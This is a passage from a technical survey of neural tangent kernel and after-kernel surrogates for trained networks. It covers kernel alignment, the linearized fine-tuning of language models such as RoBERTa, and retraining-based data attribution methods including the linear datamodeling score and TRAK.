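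A network whose features closely match the training labels can still do poorly on new inputs. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan trained 36 versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 to at least 95% training accuracy. They measured the alignment of each layer's kernel with an ideal kernel built from the labels, where 1 is a perfect match. One network's last-layer kernel scored nearly 1 on the training images, but the network's test accuracy was only 75.2%, compared with 94.7% for the best network. Across all 36 networks, the correlation between last-layer alignment and test accuracy was 0.53 when alignment was measured on training images and 0.85 when it was measured on test images. These scores are for the conjugate kernel, but they found that the eNTK's alignment also rises during training, so alignment on training data is a poor measure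 of either kernel's quality.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a case in which learning the labels made the kernel generalize worse. They trained a ResNet18 on the 400th eigenfunction of its initial eNTK, then trained two linear models, one with the initial tangent features and one with the final ones. The model with the final features fitted the training labels much faster than the other linear model but was much less accurate on test images. Its test accuracy was about the same as the network's.

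This failure is more informative about fidelity than the successes, because the network and the after-kernel can't have matched just by both being right. The after-kernel reproduced the network's low accuracy even though the initial kernel was more accurate, but it didn't necessarily make the same errors on particular images.

### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made the earliest detailed measurements of when the kernel changes during training, in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the data and compared tables of kernel values from different moments. They measured the distance between two tables as 1 minus their cosine similarity, which ignores any overall growth of the kernel. The kernel changed very quickly during the first two or three passes and then kept changing at a slower,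 constant speed, even when the learning rate stayed the same.

To find out when the kernel becomes useful, Fort and colleagues stopped ordinary training at various points, linearized the network there and trained only the linearized version. Linearizing after three or four passes over the training data gave at most a third of the error of linearizing at the start. Linearizing after 30 to 90 passes, or 15% to 45% of the way through training, gave about the same error as completing ordinary training.

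The kernel is not the only reason for that match, because the linearized network also starts from the network's own output at the moment of the switch. Vyas and colleagues omitted this output and fitted only the tangent features to the training data. They trained their network on 64,000 images and plotted the kernel's test error against training time on log-log axes. For about the first half pass through the data, the kernel barely improved, and the network behaved like its initial kernel machine. After that, the kernel's error fell along a nearly straight line until the measurements ended at 32 passes, with no sign of a slower phase.

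Vyas and colleagues consider their measurements compatible with the earlier ones and attribute the apparent conflict to the choice of axes. Suppose a kernel's error after t passes is proportional to t^(−0.3). The error drops by 19% between the first and second passes but by only 1% between the 31st and 32nd. On ordinary axes this looks like rapid learning followed by a near standstill, but on logarithmic axes it is a straight line.

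This argument covers the kernel's error but not the kernel distance that Fort and colleagues measured. If the kernel's rate of change drops sharply in the first few passes through the data and then stays constant, the slowdown is real and would remain on different axes. Both findings can be true if the kernel changes most at the beginning and its smaller later changes still improve its predictions. In that case, a surrogate built from an early kernel would miss those later improvements, even though the kernel appeared to have settled.

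Fort and colleagues also compared the linearized network with ordinary training at a very low learning rate. Ordinary training reached a lower error only when the comparison began within the first few epochs. When it began later, the two reached about the same error. The kernel therefore describes slow training well once the early changes are over, but it does not fully describe training before then, even with very small steps.

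### Silent alignment

A trained network can equal regression on its after-kernel even if its kernel changed a great deal during training, provided that the kernel changed early enough. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this early change silent alignment, because the kernel aligns with the task before the loss has noticeably fallen.

The reasoning starts from the equation for how the output changes under squared loss. Suppose that after some moment the kernel only grows, so that Kₜ = g(t)K∞, where g(t) is a single number and K∞ is the final kernel. The equation becomes

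df(x)/dt = −η g(t) Σ K∞(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This is the equation for a fixed kernel with a learning rate that varies over time. The varying rate changes the speed of training but not the final solution, which is regression with the kernel K∞, apart from a remainder left by what the network computed before that moment. This remainder is negligible when the initial weights are small. In a homogeneous network of degree L with initial weights of size σ, it is of order σ^L.

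The cubic network from the comparison of exact formulas behaves this way. When it started at u = (1, 0.5), its trained output on the input (0, 1) was 0.293, while after-kernel regression gave 0.101. When it starts at (0.1, 0.05), the trained output is 0.0009 and the regression gives 0.00004, so the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.0008. But the network's own output also falls almost to zero, so smaller initial weights make the surrogate more faithful here partly by changing the function that the network learns.

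Atanasov and colleagues calculated when the kernel aligns and when the loss begins to fall in two-layer linear networks. If s is the strength of the target signal and σ is the scale of the initial weights, the kernel aligns after a time of about 1/s, but the loss begins to fall only after about (1/s) log(s/σ²). With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, these times are 1 and 4.6. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises the second time to 9.2 but doesn't change the first, so smaller initial weights leave more time for the kernel to settle before the loss falls.

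This analysis also requires whitened data, meaning inputs rescaled to vary equally in every direction. Otherwise the first layer initially turns toward the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose the target depends equally on two coordinates, one with a variance of 10 and the other with a variance of 1. The first layer then starts along (10, 1) but has to end up along (1, 1), about 39 degrees away. It makes this turn while the loss is falling, so the kernel is still changing direction when it should only be growing.

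Nonlinear networks behaved similarly in experiments. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel's alignment settled at around time 50, before the loss began to fall at around time 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs on test images, while regression with the initial kernel did not. On CIFAR-10 images, the match was worse the less whitened the data were, but the final kernel still predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial one.

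Ordinary image classifiers usually meet neither condition, because their initial weights are not especially small and their images are not whitened. In the network of Vyas and colleagues, the kernel also kept improving while the error fell, which doesn't happen in silent alignment. So although silent alignment shows that feature learning and kernel regression are compatible, it probably doesn't explain why the after-kernel matched that network's accuracy.

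### Results since 2025

Later work has mostly studied how the kernel changes and what effect the changes have. Lauditi and colleagues derived explicit kernels for infinitely wide networks that learn features, covering Bayesian networks and networks trained by gradient flow with weight decay. In both cases the trained network is still a kernel machine, but its kernel depends on the data. These adaptive kernels had lower test losses than the fixed kernels of lazy training.

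Large learning rates appear to help the kernel adapt. Long compared networks trained to the same loss with different learning rates and found that larger rates produced kernels with lower test errors. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies training at the edge of stability, where the steps are so large that the loss no longer falls smoothly but still falls over longer periods. It finds that such training increases the kernel's alignment with the target and explains why this happens in two-layer linear networks. This effect may partly explain why the network of Vyas and colleagues lost most of its advantage at a very small learning rate, but there is still no theory for deep nonlinear networks.

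Other results weaken the case that similar learning curves indicate a shared mechanism. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that increasing network size and increasing the amount of data give similar scaling exponents but have opposite effects on the eNTK. Network size affects the kernel's overall magnitude at the start of training, while the amount of data affects how that magnitude changes later. If similar exponents can arise from different internal changes in one kind of network, a surrogate could also match the network's exponent through a different mechanism.

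Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) extended such measurements to language models in *Spectral Reach*, training Llama 2 models of several sizes on simple stories. They tracked the spectral position, which shows whether learning currently depends on large or small eigenvalues of the eNTK. It is the average of the eigenvalues, each divided by their sum, weighted by how much of the current loss gradient lies along each eigenvector. If three eigenvalues make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the total, the position is 0.9 when the whole gradient lies along the first eigenvector and 0.01 when it lies along the third. Nikolaou and colleagues calculate it from the gradients of individual examples, without building the kernel, so measuring it less than doubles the compute needed for training.

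The spectral position fell during training and reached lower values in larger models, which also had lower losses. Models that could still learn features compensated for the weaker signal with larger gradients, while models with frozen features stalled. This could matter for surrogates fitted with a penalty. Kernel ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies the component with eigenvalue κ by κ/(κ + λ), so it keeps only about 1% of a component whose eigenvalue is a hundredth of λ. If the later learning of large models lies in such components of the after-kernel, a strongly penalised surrogate would miss much of that learning. Nikolaou and colleagues did not fit surrogates, so this remains to be tested.

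Two physics studies from October 2026 again favour the after-kernel over the initial one. In the reconstruction of quark distributions by Elmer and colleagues, the initial kernel failed to reproduce the peak of the curve, and the trained kernel captured only part of the network's behaviour. In the study of superconductors by Kaplan and colleagues, after-kernel regression was nearly as accurate as the network. This study also provides some evidence on whether an after-kernel contains more than the labels. Two dimensions accounted for 92% of the variation in the trained kernel, as one would expect if training had encoded the labels in the features. Yet the compounds closest to a well-known copper-based superconductor tended to be chemically related to it, and their transition temperatures still varied by about 20 kelvins in either direction, so at least in this example the kernel's similarities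 were not just a copy of the labels.

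## Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model to a task instead of training a new one. The pretrained model has already learned to predict words in a very large body of text, and developers fine-tune it by training it a little further on examples of the task, such as reviews labelled positive or negative. Fine-tuning is the most favourable practical case for a kernel surrogate because the parameters start from a useful point and move little.

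The short distance helps because the error of a first-order Taylor expansion grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving a tenth as far leaves about a hundredth of the error. The starting point also helps, because the initial kernel is the eNTK of the pretrained network, whose tangent features already reflect what the network learned about language. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument about distance for image models, then fine-tunes the linearized network itself, which makes the linear description exact. Anyone who fine-tunes the ordinary network still has to measure how good the approximation is.

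Even an exact surrogate would explain only part of each answer, because the linearized network's output includes the pretrained network's output. If the pretrained network gives a review a logit of 3 for "positive" and fine-tuning raises it to 4, the fine-tuning examples account for only the increase of 1.

### Prompts and kernel behaviour

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested on 14 classification tasks whether fine-tuning amounts to lazy training. The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words, and only 16 or 64 training examples per class. Such a model can be made into a classifier in two ways. Standard fine-tuning adds a last layer with one logit per class. To classify a review, prompt-based fine-tuning adds a phrase such as "It was …" and compares the logits that the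 model already computes for "great" and "terrible".

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines kernel behaviour as training in which the network's output changes as its linearization predicts and its tangent features stay close to those of the pretrained network. It proves that prompt-based fine-tuning behaves this way in the limit of infinite width if the prompt suits the task, meaning that the pretrained network's error on every example goes to zero as its width grows. The parameters then need to move only slightly. A randomly initialised last layer can't meet this condition because it makes large errors at first, however wide the network is. The theorem therefore covers the cases in which the pretrained network has the least to learn from the fine-tuning examples.

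The experiments confirmed that prompts matter. On some tasks, kernel regression was 3 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuning with a prompt, but up to 16 points less accurate without one. The table gives some of the accuracies with prompts, in percent, for 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | "It was …" | 89.7 | 89.2 |
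| Sentiment (MR) | "It was …" | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | "This is …" | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | "This article is about … news" | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Polarity of an opinion (MPQA) | "It was …" | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | Blank between the sentences | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | Blank and a colon | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved by the kernel if kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned network's performance. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks by this standard. They also checked the two properties directly, counting linearization as holding if the linearized network achieves at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the features as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries is below 2.0. Eight tasks consistently passed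 all three tests.

They chose these thresholds by hand, and the thresholds are lenient for judging a surrogate. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, a linearized network with 80% accuracy passes, although it must disagree with the fine-tuned network on at least a tenth of the inputs. A kernel entry can more than double and still pass the test for fixed features.

Five tasks, including MPQA, SNLI and TREC, consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, saying that a colon gives the model little information about what kind of answer to give, and that "It was …" fits poorly after the one- or two-word phrases in MPQA. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the theory would suggest the opposite of what happened on SNLI and RTE, which both test whether one sentence implies another. On SNLI, the pretrained network already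 did much better than chance, yet the kernel did poorly. On RTE, the pretrained network was close to chance, yet the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning.

The AG News results show that equal accuracy is not enough to establish that fine-tuning behaves like the kernel. The kernel solved this task, but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task through kernel behaviour, but that the most accurate learning rate was larger and led to more complex training.

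Adam also needs a different kernel. Early in training, its steps depend mainly on the sign of each gradient entry, so the matching kernel is ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), with both gradients taken at the pretrained parameters. This kernel is not symmetric, which makes the regression harder to solve, and the derivation covers only the early stage of training.

### A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights

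Instead of hoping that the parameters stay close to their pretrained values θ₀, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty that keeps them there. Fine-tuning then minimises

Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, they apply it selectively, only to parameters that the loss gradient is already pushing back toward their pretrained values. The penalty then never works against the loss, which may help explain why it costs little accuracy.

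Their bounds assume that the penalty is always on. Let E be the size of the pretrained network's error on the training examples. Let L be the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the parameters move, and M the fastest rate at which the tangent features can change. After training for time t, the parameters have moved at most

2LE (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Without the penalty, this limit is 2LEt, which grows for as long as training continues. With it, the limit never exceeds 2LE/λ. The gap between the outputs of the network and the linearized network on the training examples is then at most

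2L²E (4ME/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

The bound depends on smoothness because the kernel can change only as fast as the tangent features do. If M is small, the network's parameters can move some distance before its kernel differs much from the initial one. The bound also depends on training time because any difference between the kernels keeps driving the two outputs apart, and the bound adds up these effects without allowing for later corrections.

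The "+ 1" arises because the proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearized network trained without it. The two can therefore differ even if the network is perfectly linear. For example, the model f = θ, starting at 0 with a target of 1, reaches 1 without the penalty. With the penalty applied throughout training, it settles at 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 2 and 0.17 for λ = 10. A stronger penalty widens the gap here, although both models are the same linear function of θ.

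The bound guarantees little. For example, if L = E = 1 and M = 0.5, the bound on the gap at time 10 is 200 without the penalty, 54 for λ = 1, 24 for λ = 10 and 21 for λ = 50. The penalty lowers the bound a great deal, but the true gap can't exceed 2, because neither model's training error rises above its initial value of 1. All four bounds pass 2 by about time 1, when the linearized network still has at least 13% of the initial error left in every component.

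The argument for the penalty still fails when the network is smoother. With M = 0.01, the bound stays below 2 until about time 7 without the penalty, but only until time 1.1 with λ = 10, because the "+ 1" term now dominates.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also estimated how smooth RoBERTa is near its pretrained weights, but those estimates don't supply the missing constants. The bounds depend on how much the output changes when the parameters move, and the researchers measured how much it changes between pairs of inputs.

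### Results for RoBERTa

The experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that freezes each selected weight matrix and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to the frozen one. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, LoRA with rank 8 trains 12,288 values instead of 589,824. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a large enough rank barely changes the kernel, because its gradients at the start of training are random projections of the full gradients.

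Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on SST-2 and on CoLA, the grammaticality task that Engel and colleagues used for BERT. In the table, "divergence" is the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of the linearized network, and "gap" is the distance between their outputs.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: divergence | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy (%) | SST-2: divergence | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy (%) |
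|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 0.540 | 2.791 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 1.28 | 80.15 | 0.578 | 3.397 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 1.32 | 80.15 | 0.560 | 3.331 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 1.27 | 80.24 | 0.545 | 3.217 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 1.25 | 79.38 | 0.517 | 2.957 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1.39 | 80.44 | 0.476 | 2.635 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 0.433 | 2.303 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.106 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 0.320 | 1.712 | 89.3 |

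Raising the penalty strength from 0 to 10 lowers the divergence by about a third on CoLA and a fifth on SST-2, and accuracy hardly changes. A strength of 50 lowers the divergence further but reduces accuracy by 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2.

The output gap doesn't shrink steadily as the penalty gets stronger. On SST-2, a weak penalty of 0.1 raises the gap from 2.791 to 3.397, and it falls below its original value only at a strength of 5. On CoLA, the gap goes up and down, and at a strength of 5 it is almost as large as without the penalty. The figures come from a single point in training, so some of this variation may be noise.

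The penalty affected the parameters much more than the outputs. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance the parameters moved by 87%, from 2.519 to 0.336. If the gap between the network and its linearization came only from the network's curvature, it should have fallen in proportion to the square of that distance, or by about 98%, but it fell by 17%. The mismatch in the proof may explain this. If the linearized network had no penalty in the experiment either, it could have moved away from the penalized network. Comparing both models at the same parameters, as Malladi and colleagues did, would separate this effect from curvature.

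The remaining divergence is also large for a two-class task. If the network gave its answer a probability of 0.95 on every input, a model that always outputs 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.49 from the network. The linearized network's divergence of 0.433 on SST-2 would be only slightly better than that, and its 0.540 without the penalty would be worse. On CoLA, the divergence of 0.138 would be equivalent to giving the network's answer a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.95. These comparisons only indicate the scale, because the network's actual confidence may differ.

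The results therefore show only that a strong penalty brings a small network somewhat closer to a linearized one on two tasks, which doesn't support the title. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of linearity applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, so it doesn't explain ordinary fine-tuning. Their theory also assumes squared loss and gradient descent, but the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW.

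### Predicting how well fine-tuning will work

A kernel may predict which tasks or layers will fine-tune well even if it can't reproduce individual outputs. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested this with the condition number of the initial kernel, (λmax + σ)/(λmin + σ), where λmax and λmin are its largest and smallest eigenvalues and σ is a small constant. They computed it from 32 training examples before fine-tuning. For Yelp reviews, the computation took about four minutes and the fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

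They fine-tuned four selections of layers and weight matrices on each of four tasks. The table gives the range of results across these selections.

| Task | Condition number | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.15 to 73.44 |
| SST-2 | 451 to 6,792 | 82.68 to 83.60 |
| Yelp | 39 to 4,167 | 88.20 to 88.24 |
| IMDb | 10 to 5,899 | 89.49 to 89.56 |

For a given selection, tasks with lower condition numbers mostly had higher accuracy. But this comparison covers only four tasks, which also differ in many other ways. OPT-125M, a small decoder model, had its lowest condition number on IMDb, but its accuracy was 70.0% there and 82.1% on Yelp.

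The evidence for choosing layers is weaker. On SST-2, accuracy fell steadily as the condition number rose. But on IMDb, accuracy varied by only 0.07 points while the condition number varied about 600-fold, so there was almost no difference in accuracy to predict.

The theory doesn't clearly explain the pattern either. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that the training error of kernel regression lies between limits proportional to 1/(σ + λmax)² and 1/(σ + λmin)². In their experiments, λmin was almost always close to zero, so the condition number mainly reflected λmax. A larger λmax reduces the lower limit, which if anything would allow lower training error on tasks with high condition numbers.

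Other methods predict performance more directly. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) uses a first-order approximation to estimate the results of fine-tuning on different subsets of data without a full training run for each. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses no kernel and predicts performance from descriptions of the dataset and a short trial run. It beat several baselines on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of a seven-billion-parameter model. Accurate performance prediction is therefore not evidence that a method copies the network's decisions.

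### Larger models

The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, and they generate long answers instead of choosing between two labels. This makes output fidelity harder to achieve. If a surrogate matched the model's next token 99% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 100-token answer only 37% of the time.

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four larger models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA, another method that trains few parameters, and full fine-tuning. They compared the kernel before and after training on a fixed set of inputs. The cosine similarity between the two tables of kernel values was usually above 0.99, and with full fine-tuning it was at least 0.985 in nearly every case. In one test it stayed above 0.99 for 50 passes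 through the data. By contrast, the kernels of image classifiers trained from scratch change rapidly in the first few passes.

This is good evidence that the kernel's overall direction is stable, but the cosine can stay high even when the kernel changes in ways that matter for attribution. Suppose every similarity is about 1, with variations of about 0.05 that determine which examples are most similar. If fine-tuning replaced all these variations with unrelated ones, the cosine between the old and new tables of similarities would still be about 0.998.

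The theorem in the same study also permits some error. It treats fine-tuning as training with the initial kernel plus a disturbance. At a cosine of 0.99, this disturbance is at most 14% of the kernel's size. A disturbance that large could overwhelm the components with small eigenvalues, which a fixed kernel learns last.

This stability was useful for selecting training data. Adding 9,000 general examples chosen with the initial kernel to 1,000 examples from a specialist field raised Llama3-8B's average score from 68.7 to 76.6. The result supports using the kernel to choose data, but again it doesn't test whether the surrogate and the network agree on individual answers.

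Two other studies measure the error of the first-order approximation itself. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors of 0.018 and 0.0075 on two tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, and errors below 0.002 for Llama-2-13B. These errors should be judged against how much fine-tuning changed the outputs. If an output changed by only 0.02, an error of 0.018 would be almost as large as the change. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) examines models whose parameters moved by 0.05% to 0.25% of their overall size. Its results apply to longer fine-tuning runs only if the parameter changes stay within that range.

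*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, for a class of networks that includes transformer decoders, the architecture of most current language models. Like the earlier theorems, this result requires the network to be sufficiently wide.

### Reinforcement learning

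Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) writes the change in the model's log-probabilities at each step as a sum over the sampled answers, weighted by reward and by the eNTK. The kernel can change from step to step, so the formula doesn't require lazy training.

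Tomihari uses the eNTK to explain why reinforcement learning makes answers less varied. In two models with about three billion parameters, the last-layer activations of different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 and 0.66. If these similarities are never negative, the part of a rewarded update that comes from the conjugate kernel, one component of the eNTK, raises the sampled token's score more than any other token's, even in unrelated contexts. The model therefore becomes more confident in what it already tends to write. The explanation covers a general tendency and doesn't test whether one fixed kernel can reproduce the trained model.

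Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found largely linear training dynamics in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers. In their main experiment, more than 70% of the weights followed a straight line over training time with an R² above 0.7, and the log-probabilities of most tokens did too. In supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the typical R² for the weights was only about 0.4.

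This is linearity in time, however, whereas a linearized network is linear in its parameters. Suppose a model outputs w², and w rises steadily from 1 to 2. A straight line fits the output over time with an R² of 0.99, but the linearization at w = 1 predicts a rise of 2 when the actual rise is 3. Testing the linearized network would require comparing the observed output changes with those that the tangent features predict. The study's theoretical explanation assumes lazy training, so it isn't evidence that the training was lazy. The experiments also suggest that small parameter changes are not the main cause of the linearity in time, since the weights still followed straight lines at a tenfold higher learning rate.

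Reinforcement learning creates a further problem for data attribution because the model samples new training answers as it changes. A sum over training examples would therefore require a record of every sampled answer and its reward, much as the path kernel requires a record of the whole training run.

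## Retraining tests of the attributions

The strongest practical test of an explanation by training examples is to check its counterfactual fidelity directly, by changing the training set and retraining the network. If the explanation attributes a network's answer of "deer" to ten deer pictures, someone can delete them, retrain the network and compare the actual change in its output with the predicted change. Comparing the surrogate's outputs with the network's on a test set can't replace this experiment, because the training set stays the same. Deleting a single picture out of 50,000 usually has too small an effect to measure, so most studies delete many at once.

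### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed a standard version of the test, the linear datamodeling score. For one test image, it takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output for the test image.
3. For each subset, add up the attributions of the training examples it contains.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs, which compares only their ranks.

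A method's score is the average over many test images. Suppose a training set has four pictures and, for a new photograph of a deer, a surrogate assigns attributions of 0.5 to deer A, 0.4 to deer B, −0.3 to an antelope and 0.1 to a cat. Four retrained networks might give the following results.

| Subset | Sum of attributions | Rank | Logit after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer A, deer B | 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
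| Deer A, antelope | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Deer B, cat | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Antelope, cat | −0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1 in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 2. With m subsets, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus 6 times this sum divided by m(m² − 1), which is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 here. Multiplying every attribution by 1,000 would not change the score. Because all subsets have the same size, adding the same constant to every attribution would not change it either, so the bias term b/N in a kGLM's attributions has no effect.

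Networks retrained on the same data also differ, because each run starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. Suppose the choice of subset causes a variance of 1 in the output and the random seed causes a variance of 4. Even perfect attributions would then have a correlation of only √(1/5) ≈ 0.45 with the outputs of single networks. Averaging five networks per subset cuts the seed variance to 0.8 and raises this maximum correlation to √(1/1.8) ≈ 0.75. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the training set, and averaged five networks per subset. Some seed noise remains, so a score well below 1 doesn't by itself show that the attributions are wrong.

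### Share of the output and effect of removal

A training example's share of the surrogate's output, Wᵢ k(x, xᵢ), differs from the effect of removing the example. The difference is easy to calculate for kernel regression, where the weights are α = K⁻¹y, K is the matrix of similarities between training examples, and y is the vector of their targets.

Fitting the regression without example i gives the same result as keeping the example but changing its target until its weight αᵢ becomes zero. If the target changes by c, the weight changes by c(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, so the required change is c = −αᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The prediction for x changes by [k(x, X)K⁻¹]ᵢ for each unit of change in that target. Removing example i therefore lowers the prediction by

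αᵢ [k(x, X)K⁻¹]ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The share αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) depends on the other examples only through the weight αᵢ. The effect of removing example i also depends on how well the other examples can replace it, and the inverse matrix K⁻¹ contains that information.

A training picture's share of a prediction can be much larger than the effect of removing it, as an example with two nearly identical training pictures shows. Suppose each has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.99 with the other picture and 0.9 with a new photograph, and both have the target 1. Solving for the weights gives 0.5025 each, so each picture contributes 0.452 to a prediction of 0.9045. If we remove one picture and refit, the weight of the other rises to 1 and the prediction becomes 0.9. The removal effect is 0.0045, a hundredth of the share. Removing both pictures lowers the prediction to zero, a drop 100 times the sum of the two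 separate effects.

An attribution method can score well in a retraining test at one removal rate and poorly at another, because the measured effect of a picture depends on how much data is removed. With random halves, the second picture is missing about half the time, so including the first raises the prediction by an average of (0.0045 + 0.9)/2 = 0.452, exactly its share. If only 1% of the data is missing, the average effect is 0.013. Park and colleagues checked their own method by testing attributions built for half-size subsets on three-quarter-size subsets. The attributions remained predictive, though somewhat less so.

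### TRAK

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, uses a tangent-kernel surrogate to estimate the effects of removing training examples. Park and colleagues linearize the network at its trained parameters θ*. For a classifier, they linearize log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Training this surrogate on other data is then a logistic regression on the tangent features.

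They next project each gradient onto a smaller number of random dimensions, 20,000 for CIFAR-10. To estimate the result of refitting without example i, they take one Newton step from θ*: they approximate the remaining loss by a quadratic function and move straight to its minimum. Let φ(x) be the projected tangent features of x, let Φ be the table with one row of features per training example, and let pᵢ be the network's probability for the correct class of example i. The estimate, after Park and colleagues drop two factors that did not help in experiments, is

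φ(x) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ).

Finally, they average the results over several networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and set small scores to zero when there are more than two classes.

This formula closely resembles the removal effect in kernel regression. If the regression has a ridge penalty λ, the removal effect can be rewritten as

[k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ),

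where the leverage hᵢ is the rate at which the fitted value for example i follows its own target. The first factor equals φ(x) · (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ). TRAK has the same factor without the penalty, replaces the remaining error yᵢ − f(xᵢ) with 1 − pᵢ, and leaves out the leverage. Its scores therefore need not add up to the network's output. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that TRAK is also fundamentally similar to an influence function that uses the Fisher information matrix to describe the curvature of the loss.

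Park and colleagues measured how much each factor in the formula matters, using the cat and dog images of CIFAR-10. The full formula scored 0.499, which fell to 0.391 without 1 − pᵢ and to 0.056 without the inverse matrix. Without the matrix, the formula is a similarity multiplied by a weight, as in the representer formulas. The low score is indirect evidence against reading such products as the effects of removing training examples, but the experiment didn't test the kGLM, whose weights come from a fit.

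The derivation doesn't fully explain TRAK's success. In theory, the Newton step should include a matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), one of the two factors TRAK drops, but including it lowered the score to 0.403. Including the other factor, the leverage, made no difference.

### Early scores

The next table gives scores from Park and colleagues' 2023 study, with the number of trained networks each method used in brackets. Datamodels come from retraining on thousands of random subsets and fitting one weight per training example to the results, so with enough retraining they approach the best possible additive attribution. In the QNLI task, a language model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

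| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.056 (100) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.1445 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

TRAK did better than datamodels built from hundreds of times as many networks, though datamodels can overtake it if they are built from even more. The influence functions were at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues computed them only for the last layer. Including more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory.

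They did not include Yeh and colleagues' representer points among their baselines. The nearest comparison is a version of TRAK that uses last-layer activations instead of tangent features. With 100 networks, it scored 0.198 on cats and dogs (against 0.516 with tangent features), 0.120 on CIFAR-10 (against 0.413) and 0.195 on QNLI (against 0.589). Yet in Engel and colleagues' comparison, the surrogate built from the conjugate kernel, which also uses last-layer activations, reproduced BERT's answers better than the tangent kernels did. Last-layer activations are therefore enough to copy a network's answers, even though they contain much less information about how those answers depend on the training data.

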